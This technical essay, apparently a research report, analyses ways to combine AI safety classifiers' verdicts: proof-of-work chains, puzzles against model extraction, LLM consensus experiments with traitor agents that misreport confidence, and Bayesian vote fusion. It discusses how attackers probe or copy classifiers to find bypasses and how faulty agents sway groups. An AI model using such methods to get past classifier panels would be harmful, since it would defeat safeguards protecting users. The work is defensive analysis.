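Chain quality is the share of blocks that come from honest miners, and it can be lower than their share of the computing power. An attacker can keep a newly found block secret until an honest miner publishes a competing one, then release its own. In the worst case, the attacker's block reaches the other miners first, they build on it, and the honest miner's block drops out of the chain. Suppose honest miners find 70 blocks while the attacker finds 30. The attacker's 30 blocks can displace 30 honest ones, leaving a chain of 70 blocks, 30 of them the attacker's. The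 attacker then has 43% of the chain with 30% of the computing power. In general, Garay and colleagues proved that this strategy can give the attacker a share of about *t*/(*n* − *t*) and that no strategy can give it much more.

The attacker's blocks remain a minority only if *t*/(*n* − *t*) is below one half, or equivalently if *t* is below *n*/3. An attacker with 40% of the computing power could fill two-thirds of the chain and overturn a unanimous honest vote.

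The third protocol raises the limit to one half by separating votes from blocks. A vote is now a small message with its own proof of work, and any miner can include other miners' votes in its blocks. If the attacker displaces an honest block, the next honest miner to find a block can include the votes from the displaced one. The chain only has to contain an honest block from time to time, which chain quality guarantees as long as the attacker has less than half the computing power. The number of votes on each side then directly reflects computing power.

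Miners now have two puzzles, so an attacker could concentrate on one of them. Suppose honest miners have 60% of the computing power and divide it equally, 30% for blocks and 30% for votes. An attacker with the other 40% could use all of it on votes and produce most of them. Garay and colleagues prevent this with "2-for-1" proof of work, in which each trial hashes the proposed block and the vote together. If the result begins with enough zeros, the miner has found a block, and if it ends with enough zeros, the miner has produced a vote. Each trial has the same chance at both, and success at one does not affect the chance of the other. The attacker can't shift effort from blocks to votes because every trial counts toward both.

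All three protocols use the same kind of validity as before, so they guarantee a particular result only when all honest miners start with the same bit. Garay and colleagues also point out that parties can reach the same limit of one half without proof of work if they have a public-key infrastructure, a trusted record of which signing key belongs to whom. Their work shows how to reach that limit among parties who have no such record.

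### A fixed panel of classifiers

A company that runs four classifiers knows there are four and can give each a signing key, so it has the public-key infrastructure that the third protocol does without. If it built a blockchain anyway, it would have to decide who can mine. If outsiders can mine, anyone with more computing power than the panel can decide which requests get through. If only the panel can mine, the company needs a list of permitted miners, and once it has that list it can count their votes directly.

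Bitcoin also has a safeguard that classifiers lack. Nakamoto notes that a miner with most of the computing power can reverse its own recent payments but cannot take money that never belonged to it, because honest participants reject blocks with invalid transactions. They identify these by checking the signatures and whether the coins have already been spent. Verdicts have no comparable check. The chain's rules can reject an entry that is neither "allow" nor "block", but they cannot distinguish a mistaken "allow" from a correct one. Proof of work shows that somebody used computing power to solve a hash puzzle, which is unrelated to how well a classifier assessed the request.

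Votes on the chain would count in proportion to that computation. Consider three honest classifiers with these invented figures:

| Classifier | Share of computing power | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

On a long chain, A produces about 60% of the votes, so the majority bit is always A's verdict. The panel misses 40% of harmful requests, and B and C might as well not be there. With a 2-of-3 rule, a miss requires at least two classifiers to be wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

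0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.082,

or about 8%. The chain's result breaks none of the guarantees, even when B and C both return "block", because A is an honest miner and "allow" was its starting bit.

If each of the three classifiers has less than half of the computing power, any two outweigh the third, and a sufficiently long chain gives the same result as the 2-of-3 rule. On a shorter chain, the minority can win by luck. Suppose classifier A has 45% of the computing power and is the only one to vote "allow". Even if nobody cheats, A finds most of the blocks about 37% of the time on a chain of 11 blocks and about 16% of the time on a chain of 101. An aggregator would get the 2-of-3 result every time from three messages. The company could instead allocate computing power according to accuracy, but if it knows how accurate its classifiers are, the aggregator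 can weight their votes without any puzzles.

Proof of work would also add delay, and a chatbot's user will not wait for even one Bitcoin block. A private chain between machines in the same building could produce blocks much faster, because messages arrive sooner. But the classifiers would still need many blocks for each decision, while PBFT needs only a few rounds of messages.

A search found no published system that uses proof of work to combine classifiers' verdicts. The closest matches concern ensemble learning, which combines several models' predictions. *BagChain* (2025) describes a blockchain that uses bagging, in which models train on different random samples of the data, and *Consensus learning* (2024) proposes a decentralized form of ensemble learning. *ModelChain* (2018) is a design for healthcare institutions that jointly train a predictive model on a private blockchain. It supplements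 proof of work with a "proof-of-information" step, which gives the right to update the model to the site expected to hold the most information. ModelChain needed this separate rule because proof of work alone does not give more influence to the participants who know most, which is also its weakness for combining classifiers' verdicts.

Another approach replaces the hashing with useful work. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) describes a scheme in which miners earn blocks by running a public AI model on users' queries. A miner picks a query at random, computes the answer using randomness drawn from the blockchain, and wins a block if a hash that depends on the answer is low enough. The miner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran the model correctly without revealing the answer to others. In a panel of classifiers, such a proof could expose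 a traitor that reports a verdict its model did not produce. This benefit comes from the zero-knowledge proof, which an aggregator could check without any blockchain. The proof doesn't help with honest mistakes, because a model can run correctly and still miss a harmful request.

### Puzzles as a price on queries

Proof of work has an older use that doesn't need a blockchain. In the early 1990s, Dwork and Naor proposed deterring junk mail by requiring senders to do a computation for each message. An AI company could require users to solve a puzzle in the same way before they get an answer. This might slow down an attacker who keeps sending variants of a request until the classifiers let one through, but it wouldn't help combine the classifiers' verdicts.

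*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes proof of work as a defence against model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. Extraction matters for safety classifiers too, because someone with a good copy of a filter can test requests against it in private. The paper mentions spammers who might use a copied spam filter this way.

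The scheme tries to make attackers do more work than ordinary users. The defender trains a set of models, 250 of them in some experiments, which vote on each query. Answering reveals little about the training data when the models agree and more when they disagree. The server keeps a running total of this leakage for each user and compares it with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the user's next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The server sets this time by choosing how many zero bits the solution's hash must have.

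The experiments used image classifiers. These are the results for a model that recognizes handwritten digits:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, with digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
| Attacker with digits and an efficient training method | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

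The puzzles raised the time needed by the attacker with unrelated photographs almost 300-fold, to about six hours. The attacker with real digits needed hardly more time than before and ended up with the best copy, because its queries looked like everyone else's. Someone probing a safety classifier could be in either position. Strings of random characters would probably take much longer to submit, but a harmful request that reads like an ordinary question might take almost no extra time, and that is the kind an operator most needs to stop.

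The scheme also brings back the Sybil problem, this time among the users. It keeps a separate total for each user, so an attacker can spread its queries over many accounts and do little work for each query. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the amount of work on each query alone, but leave this for future research. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of campaigns to copy Claude's abilities that involved more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

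If every query requires the same amount of computation, the system doesn't need to identify users, but the amount has to be small enough for ordinary queries. Testers of Anthropic's exchange classifier needed about 111,000 attempts for each serious bypass. If each attempt required a second of computation, that would take one computer 31 hours, or a hundred rented computers less than 20 minutes. Requiring 20 seconds per attempt would keep the single computer busy for 26 days, but ordinary users would also wait 20 seconds for every answer. These times leave out the work of thinking up the attempts, which may take the attacker far more effort than the puzzles. Once one attacker has found a request that works, others can copy it and do the computation for only one query.

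Specialized hardware gives attackers a further advantage. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) looked for ways to slow down AI agents that overload websites, and rejected hash puzzles because attackers with graphics processors or networks of hijacked computers can solve them easily. It proposed word puzzles that a language model has to reason through, which cost up to 9.2 times as much to solve as to generate. In a test on a live website, an AI agent solved all the puzzles in two to five minutes, while human participants took 11 minutes to solve only some of them. A chatbot that required users to solve such puzzles would burden its human customers more than an automated attacker.

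Later work on extraction has mostly focused on other approaches. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists calibrated proof of work alongside defenses that distort a model's answers, and argues that all of them trade accuracy for security. This criticism fits the distorting defenses better, since puzzles slow users down but leave the answers unchanged. *Caliber*, a distorting defense, adds random noise to the scores that a suspicious account receives, so an attacker must repeat a query many times and average the results to recover the true score. Wang and colleagues proved how many repeats a single input requires, but not how many queries it takes to copy the whole model. An operator of safety classifiers can more easily withhold the scores altogether, since users only need the decision.

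*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for traffic in which the attacker's queries may come from several accounts and be mixed with harmless ones. The detector suits an operator worried about probing better than a fixed proof-of-work requirement does, because it does not assume that each account is either entirely innocent or carrying out a whole attack. An operator could also combine the two by requiring puzzles only for traffic that a detector flags, which would spare most ordinary users the wait.

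## What happened when language models were put into consensus protocols?

deVadoss and Artzt reported no experiments with their proposal, but other researchers have tested language models in consensus protocols. The participants are usually "agents", language models that answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Most of the tests used mathematics problems or asked the agents to agree on a number, so they are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. One group did include a safety test and reported success with six of seven agents faulty, whereas the one-third bound allows only two.

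### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, present CP-WBFT, a protocol in which every answer has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each agent compares its answer with those of the agents it is connected to, and adopts one of theirs if it has a higher score. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so one confident agent can outweigh six hesitant ones.

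The scores come from one of two "probes". The prompt-level probe has the model write its confidence next to its answer. The hidden-level probe is a small classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether an answer is right. The best versions of this classifier were correct on about 84% to 85% of test questions for mathematics and 93% to 95% for safety.

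The experiments connected one honest agent and six faulty ones in various networks, such as a chain, a star, or a complete network, in which every agent hears every other. Each task had ten selected questions. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the safety questions from XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive caution. The table gives the share of questions the group answered correctly, from the worst network to the best.

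| Probe | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 90–100% | 20–40% |
| Hidden-level | 100% | 100% |

In the pilot experiments and the prompt-level tests, the "malicious" agents were weaker models rather than attackers programmed to give wrong answers. They were GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same instructions as the honest agent, which was the newer GPT-4o-mini. In the pilot's complete network, an average of 4.4 of the seven agents (63%) had the right answer to the mathematics questions before any discussion. At most one of those was the honest agent, so the "malicious" agents were right more than half the time.

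The hidden-level tests started from a harder position, with only one answer in seven right, as would happen if the honest agent (Llama 3.1) was right and all six faulty agents (Llama 3) were wrong. But the six were copies of one model, and in the safety test they ran with no randomness, so they presumably all gave the same answer. If so, the probe had to choose between two answers on each of ten questions, and adding more copies of the weaker model would not have made this harder.

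The safety questions limit the result further. All ten in the pilot and the prompt-level tests were harmless, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, so those tests could reveal false alarms but not misses. The hidden-level test used a different set of ten, five of them harmful.

The prompt-level probe also has a design problem for safety decisions. It has each agent rate its confidence that it *should answer*, with the lowest scores reserved for harmful requests. An agent that is certain a request is harmful therefore reports a score near 0, and the protocol gives its opinion the least weight. On a panel deciding whether to allow or block a request, this would favor "allow" whenever the agents disagree.

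These results do not contradict the one-third bound, which rules out a guarantee against every possible behavior but not success against milder faults. The weaker models reported their confidence as instructed and did not try to deceive the others. The experiments also measured something other than Byzantine agreement, which requires the honest agents to agree with one another, because with six faulty agents out of seven there is only one honest agent.

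### Faulty agents that misreport their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object to CP-WBFT on the grounds that a real traitor could attach a confidence of 1.0 to a wrong answer. The objection applies directly to the prompt-level probe, where the agent writes its own score. The hidden-level probe's score is harder to falsify if the operator runs the models and reads their activations itself. If each agent computes and reports its score from its own machine, a traitor can falsify that score too. An operator also cannot use the hidden-level probe on a vendor's closed model without access to its activations.

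Lee and colleagues propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiver of an answer judges it:

1. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer, and sends the answer to its neighbors without the score.
2. It uses its own model to score the answers it receives.
3. From those that score lower than its own answer, it discards up to *F* of the lowest, where *F* is the number of faulty neighbors it is meant to tolerate.
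4. It rewrites its answer in light of the remaining ones, and the process repeats.

In most of the tests, four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary exchanged answers for six rounds. The adversary sent answers from a weak model and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the competition test called HMMT-25 there were three adversaries and no weaker agents. These are the results for complete networks:

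| Task and strong model | Strong agents before discussion | Honest majority after CP-WBFT | Honest majority after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

One dishonest agent was enough to ruin CP-WBFT, and SAC largely prevented the damage. It is less clear whether the discussion was worthwhile. On most of these tasks, the honest majority did about as well after SAC as a single strong agent had done before it. On HMMT-25, the four honest agents, a majority of the seven, were right every time at the start. A majority vote on the first answers would therefore have scored 100%, and the discussion lowered the score to 93%.

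Discussion also adds computation and delay. Seven agents that exchange answers for six rounds under SAC make 91 language model calls per question, compared with seven for a single vote. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025) describes a blockchain on which language models debate until they all agree. This blockchain needed up to 150 seconds to produce a block, which is too slow for a check that runs before every chatbot answer.

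SAC depends on each agent's ability to recognize a good answer. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them, and keep its own wrong answer. This would be a particular problem for safety classifiers that exchange bare verdicts, because a verdict such as "block" has no steps for another model to check, as a mathematical solution does. A classifier that has labeled a request harmless will probably give "block" a low score, so the scoring would just repeat its own verdict. The experiments also covered only one kind of attack and networks of seven or nine agents.

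### Agreeing on a number

Two other studies tested only whether agents can agree, not which agent is right. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

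The agents often failed even without any traitors. Across 600 such games, they succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. When Berdoz and colleagues removed the prompt's warning that traitors might be present, the larger model's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%.

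The next experiment added one to four traitors to eight honest agents, with 25 games for each setting. A single traitor was enough to make the success rate collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time without agreeing on a number, and the traitor rarely led them to a bad one.

These traitors were weaker than the ones in Byzantine theory, because the simulator made them send the same message to everybody. All honest agents therefore received the same list of numbers. A program of a few lines could have made them agree after one exchange, for example by always choosing the median. (No program could guarantee that the chosen number was an honest agent's starting number, since a traitor can pretend to have started with any number. But this does not explain why the games timed out.)

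Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether classical algorithms would help. They used fifteen honest agents running a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a varying number of traitors that pushed the numbers up or down. In a complete network, fifteen honest agents should tolerate up to seven traitors, but with only two, they agreed in one out of ten games at one setting of the model's randomness and in none at a higher setting. More rounds did not reliably help. With six traitors, the agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

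This is consistent with the theorem, which says only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that any group of participants will follow one. Anand and Pappas then added part of such an algorithm, a filter that runs before the model sees the numbers an agent has received. If the operator expects up to *f* traitors, the filter removes the *f* smallest and the *f* largest numbers. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, over ten games per setting, when the filter removed six numbers from each end.

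| Traitors | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when there were no traitors, presumably because it left the agents with numbers that were close together. It also worked when the traitors exceeded the one-third bound. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound only means that *some* adversary can defeat the agents. Their adversary pushed toward extreme values, which the filter removes, but a cleverer one could have proposed numbers within the honest range. On a densely connected but incomplete network, the agents did well without the filter, and it added little.

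Trimming would do less for allow-or-block verdicts. If "allow" is 0 and "block" is 1, removing the same number of votes from each end of the sorted list does not change which verdict has the majority. Trimming is more useful if the aggregator averages scores, because it prevents one classifier from dragging the average up or down with an extreme value.

### Weighting votes by quality and trust

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun et al., 2025) keeps the voting rounds of PBFT but gives some models' votes more weight than others. The model that receives a user's question acts as leader and sends its answer to the other models. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it rates its own higher. If the votes in favor carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, a second round confirms the result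 and the leader adds the answer to a blockchain.

A model's weight combines the quality of its answers with its trustworthiness. To set the starting quality weights, 15 volunteers rated ten models on tasks such as recalling earlier conversation, writing poetry and generating code. The average ratings ranged only from 77.6 to 88.7 out of 100, but the weighting formula turned them into weights from 0.027 to 0.206. The top-rated model therefore received more than seven times the weight of the lowest-rated one, although its rating was only 11 points higher.

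Luo and colleagues drew the trust weights at random from a normal distribution instead of measuring trustworthiness, and they used simulations to compare their protocol's security and speed with those of other protocols. The same volunteers also rated the answers, and preferred those of the weighted network to those of a single model picked at random from the ten. Their preference is some evidence about the quality of ordinary answers, but little evidence about resistance to traitors.

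The correctness proofs still assume that at most a third of the models are faulty, counting each model equally. Suppose that all ten models vote and the three with the highest quality weights are traitors, which is within the limit for ten. These three hold 53% of the quality weight. If quality and trust count equally and all the trust weights are the same, they have 41% of the total weight, enough to prevent any answer from reaching two-thirds. A weighted protocol therefore needs a limit on the faulty models' share of the weight. With safety classifiers, an attacker would gain the most by corrupting the most trusted one.

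### GenLayer

GenLayer is a blockchain for contracts that require judgment, such as whether a web page shows that someone has met a condition. Its validators, the computers that approve transactions, run language models. According to GenLayer's documentation, one validator acts as leader, runs the contract and proposes a result. The others run it independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only after everyone has voted, so that nobody can copy another's vote. GenLayer uses at least five validators at this stage, and a majority decides.

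Two models may word the same judgment differently, so a contract's developer chooses how to compare results. The validators can require identical outputs, use a language model to check whether two outputs are equivalent, or run a test the developer wrote. If they accept a result, anyone can appeal during a waiting period by posting a bond, as GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains. A new and larger group of validators then reconsiders the case. Further appeals can follow, and the last round is binding.

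Appeals would correct a safety system's false alarms more readily than its misses. A user whose harmless request was blocked has a reason to appeal, but a user who has just received instructions for a weapon does not. The waiting period doesn't help with misses unless the system withholds every answer until the period ends.

GenLayer justifies the vote with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each voter's probability *p* of being right is above one half. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a blog post that argues GenLayer's case, instead defines *p* as the probability that a validator votes with the eventual majority. With two options and no traitors, this *p* can't be below one half, because the majority view is by definition the one that most validators hold. The theorem then shows that a larger group finds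 its own majority view more reliably. The post makes this point too, and adds that whether the majority view matches reality depends on the validators.

The post also considers malicious validators. If they make up a share *α* of the total and always vote against the majority view of the honest ones, that view still wins in a large group when (1 − *α*)*p* is more than one half. *p* has to exceed 56% with 10% malicious validators, and 71% with 30%.

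The post argues that even copies of one model vote independently if each uses its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. This is true for any single input, just as repeated rolls of a loaded die are independent. But if a model misjudges a certain request 80% of the time, adding more copies makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. The post concedes that shared bias is a separate problem and suggests giving validators different roles, such as a skeptical lawyer or a financial auditor.

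GenLayer's incentives may make such bias harder to correct. Validators that dissent risk a financial penalty. This discourages lazy or dishonest voting, but it also punishes a validator that notices something the others missed.

A search found no independent measurement of how often GenLayer's validators reach the right result. *Beyond Consensus* reports that language models judging other models' outputs recognized more than 96% of the valid ones but less than 25% of the invalid ones. If GenLayer's validators had the same tendency, they would approve most of a leader's mistakes. However, they run the contract themselves before voting, which may make them more critical.

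### A bound for validators that err at random

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, call the underlying difficulty the "BFT-AI Paradox". Protocols such as PBFT need deterministic participants, but language models often are not deterministic, so the number of correct validators varies by chance from one input to the next. These protocols require that fewer than *n*/3 of the *n* validators be faulty. The paper lists as an open problem what should replace that limit when every validator has some error rate and some susceptibility to attack.

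Part of the difficulty disappears if ordinary code runs the protocol and the model supplies only a verdict. Under the protocol, a validator that misjudges a request but sends its verdict correctly is not faulty. The validators can therefore still agree on the list of verdicts, whatever the models' error rates, as long as the number of faulty validators stays within the original bound.

How often the agreed result will be right remains an open question, and the answer can only be a probability. Suppose there are four validators, one of them a traitor, and a rule requires three correct votes. If each honest validator errs on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The group therefore fails to produce three correct votes on more than a quarter of inputs, even though it meets the classical bound. A general bound would also have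 to account for correlated errors and for attackers who choose inputs on which the models are likely to err.

### Following the protocol, agreeing, and being right

The games with numbers mainly tested whether language models can follow a procedure that leads to agreement. The models often could not, and the filter helped because it moved part of the procedure into code. An operator of safety classifiers can put the whole procedure in code. The failures that Berdoz and colleagues found are therefore a reason not to let models negotiate a safety decision, but they don't show that a conventional protocol would fail if it took models' verdicts as inputs.

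Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Anand and Pappas counted agreement on any number as a success, and Luo and colleagues' "consensus security" is the rate at which votes pass, so neither measure shows how often a group is right. In Lee and colleagues' commonsense test, the dishonest agent reduced the accuracy of both the strong and the weaker honest agents to 17% under CP-WBFT in the complete network. The matching figures suggest that all six honest agents usually settled on the same answer, which was wrong five times out of six.

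A group can also be right without agreeing. When Zheng and colleagues used the hidden-level probe in a star network with a faulty agent at the center, the group's chosen answer was right on all ten questions in each task, although on average only two of the seven agents held that answer at the end. This is good enough for an operator with a single aggregator, because only the final decision has to be right. But only the five harmful questions in the safety test could have shown a harmful request being judged safe, so these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether weighting verdicts by confidence would let fewer harmful requests through.

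## How should the votes be counted if the classifiers err independently?

An operator with a single aggregator still has to choose how many votes block an input, or how much weight each vote gets. Researchers studied this choice long before AI classifiers existed, first for juries, in the 18th century, and later for networks of radar stations and other sensors. The basic results in both fields assume that errors are independent.

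### Condorcet's jury theorem

GenLayer cites a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If these conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

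With three voters, the majority is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, and five such voters reach 0.991. Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy more slowly when each voter is weaker. If *p* is 0.6, three voters reach 0.648, and it takes about a hundred to reach 0.98.

If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse. The weakest classifier that Faulkner and colleagues tested on attack data caught 41% of harmful inputs. A majority of five independent classifiers like it would catch only 33%. Blocking an input when any one of the five flags it would catch 93%, but if each classifier also flagged 8% of harmless inputs, that rule would block 34% of them.

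A single figure for *p* also doesn't show which errors a classifier makes. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time and meets Condorcet's condition. A common modern version of the theorem therefore applies both conditions separately to each state of the world. In the encyclopedia's example of a court, each judge must be right more than half the time about guilty defendants and more than half the time about innocent ones.

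Independence also has to hold separately for harmful and harmless inputs. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful inputs and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If one classifier errs, the input is more likely to be harmful, so the others are more likely to have erred too. Errors that are independent within each group are therefore not independent across all inputs.

### Five classifiers and five rules

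The table shows how a panel of five independent classifiers with these error rates performs under each possible voting rule. Under the 4-of-5 rule, for example, the panel catches a harmful input if exactly four classifiers or all five flag it, which has probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.919.

| Rule | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
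| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | less than 0.0001% |
| 5-of-5 | 59.0% | less than 0.000001% |

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is harmful. Per million requests, moving from 4-of-5 to 3-of-5 prevents 73 misses and adds 77 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm. Moving to 2-of-5 prevents another 8 misses but adds about 3,800 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 464 times as bad. The 1-of-5 rule is best only if a miss is more than about 205,000 times as bad.

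With five classifiers, a quorum of more than two-thirds is four votes. Byzantine protocols use this quorum to keep honest parties from committing to different values, not to balance missed harmful inputs against wrongly blocked harmless ones. If the system needs a quorum to block a request and otherwise allows it, it follows the 4-of-5 rule, which misses 8.1% of harmful inputs. If it needs a quorum to allow a request and otherwise blocks it, it follows the 2-of-5 rule, which misses 0.05%. Since the quorum is the same in both cases, the default matters far more here than the protocol.

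Requiring four of the five votes to block can still be the best rule when harmful requests are rare. If only one request in a million is harmful, all the ratios above rise about a thousandfold, and the 4-of-5 rule is best even when a miss is several hundred times as bad as a false alarm. An operator would have to work out the best rule from how bad each kind of error is and how much of the traffic is harmful.

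The same trade-off appears with real classifiers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a language model to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (the share of flagged speakers who really were members of the public), at 93.0%. Accepting a flag from either of two gave the highest recall (the share of members of the public it found), at 85.4%. A majority vote of three classified 87.7% of speakers correctly, more than any single classifier did, but all three used the same underlying model, so they were not independent.

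### One vote to brake

deVadoss and Artzt illustrate their proposal with a self-driving car. Five modules assess an object in the road. deVadoss and Artzt suppose that four of them recognize a harmless plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake. The majority overrules the fifth module, and the car drives on.

This outcome looks good to a reader who knows the object is a bag, but the car has only the votes. If each module detects a person 90% of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 2% of the time, a single vote to brake is about 205 times as likely with a bag as with a person. If the car met bags and people equally often, it should still brake if hitting a person is more than 205 times as bad as stopping for a bag, which it surely is. If it met a thousand bags for every person, hitting a person would have to be more than 205,000 times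 as bad, which is less obvious. Hard braking can cause accidents too, so a designer has to estimate the harm from each kind of error before deciding how many votes should stop the car.

The modules in the example may also use different sensors, such as cameras and radar. If the fifth module has the only sensor that works well in fog, its vote should count for more in fog than the other four.

### Weighting each vote by its reliability

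The best rule for independent votes follows from comparing expected costs. Let *π* be the share of inputs that are harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The aggregator should block when

*M* × P(harmful | votes) > *F* × P(harmless | votes).

By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as

P(votes | harmful) / P(votes | harmless) > *F*(1 − *π*) / (*Mπ*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely these votes are if the input is harmful than if it is harmless. If the errors are independent, it is the product of one factor per classifier. For a classifier that catches a share *d* of harmful inputs and blocks a share *a* of harmless ones, the factor is *d*/*a* if it votes "block" and (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*) if it votes "allow". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the aggregator adds log(*d*/*a*) for each vote to block and log((1 − *d*)/(1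 − *a*)), which is normally negative, for each vote to allow. It blocks the input if the total exceeds log(*F*(1 − *π*)/(*Mπ*)).

Chair and Varshney derived this rule for surveillance sensors in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986). If all the sensors have the same error rates, the rule reduces to a k-of-n rule, as Viswanathan and Varshney explain in their review of the field, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997).

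With unequal classifiers, the best rule may not be k-of-n for any *k*. Suppose classifier A catches 80% of harmful inputs and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, while B and C each catch 60% and block 2%. One request in a thousand is harmful, and a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 999/200, or about 5. If only A votes to block, the ratio is

(0.8/0.001) × (0.4/0.98)² ≈ 133,

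and the aggregator should block. If only B does, the ratio is about 2.5 and it should allow. If B and C outvote A, the ratio is about 180 and it should block. The best rule is therefore to block if A says so or if both B and C do. The figures below are per million requests, and the last column counts each miss as 200 false alarms.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 32 | 40,520 | 46,920 |
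| 2-of-3 | 256 | 439 | 51,639 |
| 3-of-3 | 712 | fewer than 1 | 142,400 |
| A, or both B and C | 128 | 1,398 | 26,998 |

The weighted rule halves the misses of the 2-of-3 rule because it lets the one classifier that rarely raises false alarms act alone.

The operator can also adjust each classifier's threshold, which changes *d* and *a*. The best thresholds depend on the rule that combines the votes, so in principle the operator should choose both together. This quickly becomes laborious, because with four classifiers there are 168 rules under which an extra vote to block never turns a "block" into an "allow", and with five there are 7,581. Viswanathan and Varshney add that identical thresholds are not always best even for identical sensors, though using them often reduces performance little or not at all.

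### Estimating error rates without labels

Chair and Varshney's rule needs every classifier's catch rate and false alarm rate. An operator can measure these rates on human-labeled inputs, but labels are expensive, and a test set may not resemble current traffic. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene applied the method to patient records, where the true answer to a question about a patient may never become available.

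The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority verdict on each input, and then alternates between two steps, which the documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software implementation, sets out:

1. Using the current error rates and base rate, estimate the probability that each input is harmful.
2. Using those probabilities as if they were partial labels, estimate the error rates and the base rate again.

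When classifiers B and C above flag an input that A does not, the likelihood ratio of 180 and the base rate of one in a thousand give a probability of about 15% that the input is harmful. In the second step, the method counts the input as 0.15 of a harmful input that A missed and 0.85 of a harmless input that B and C wrongly flagged. It repeats the steps until the estimates stop changing.

Without further assumptions, estimating the classifiers' error rates from their votes alone requires at least three classifiers. Three classifiers' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each classifier and the base rate. Two classifiers give only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three classifiers, a second solution fits the votes equally well, in which the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped and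 every classifier is usually wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that judge other models' answers, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority.

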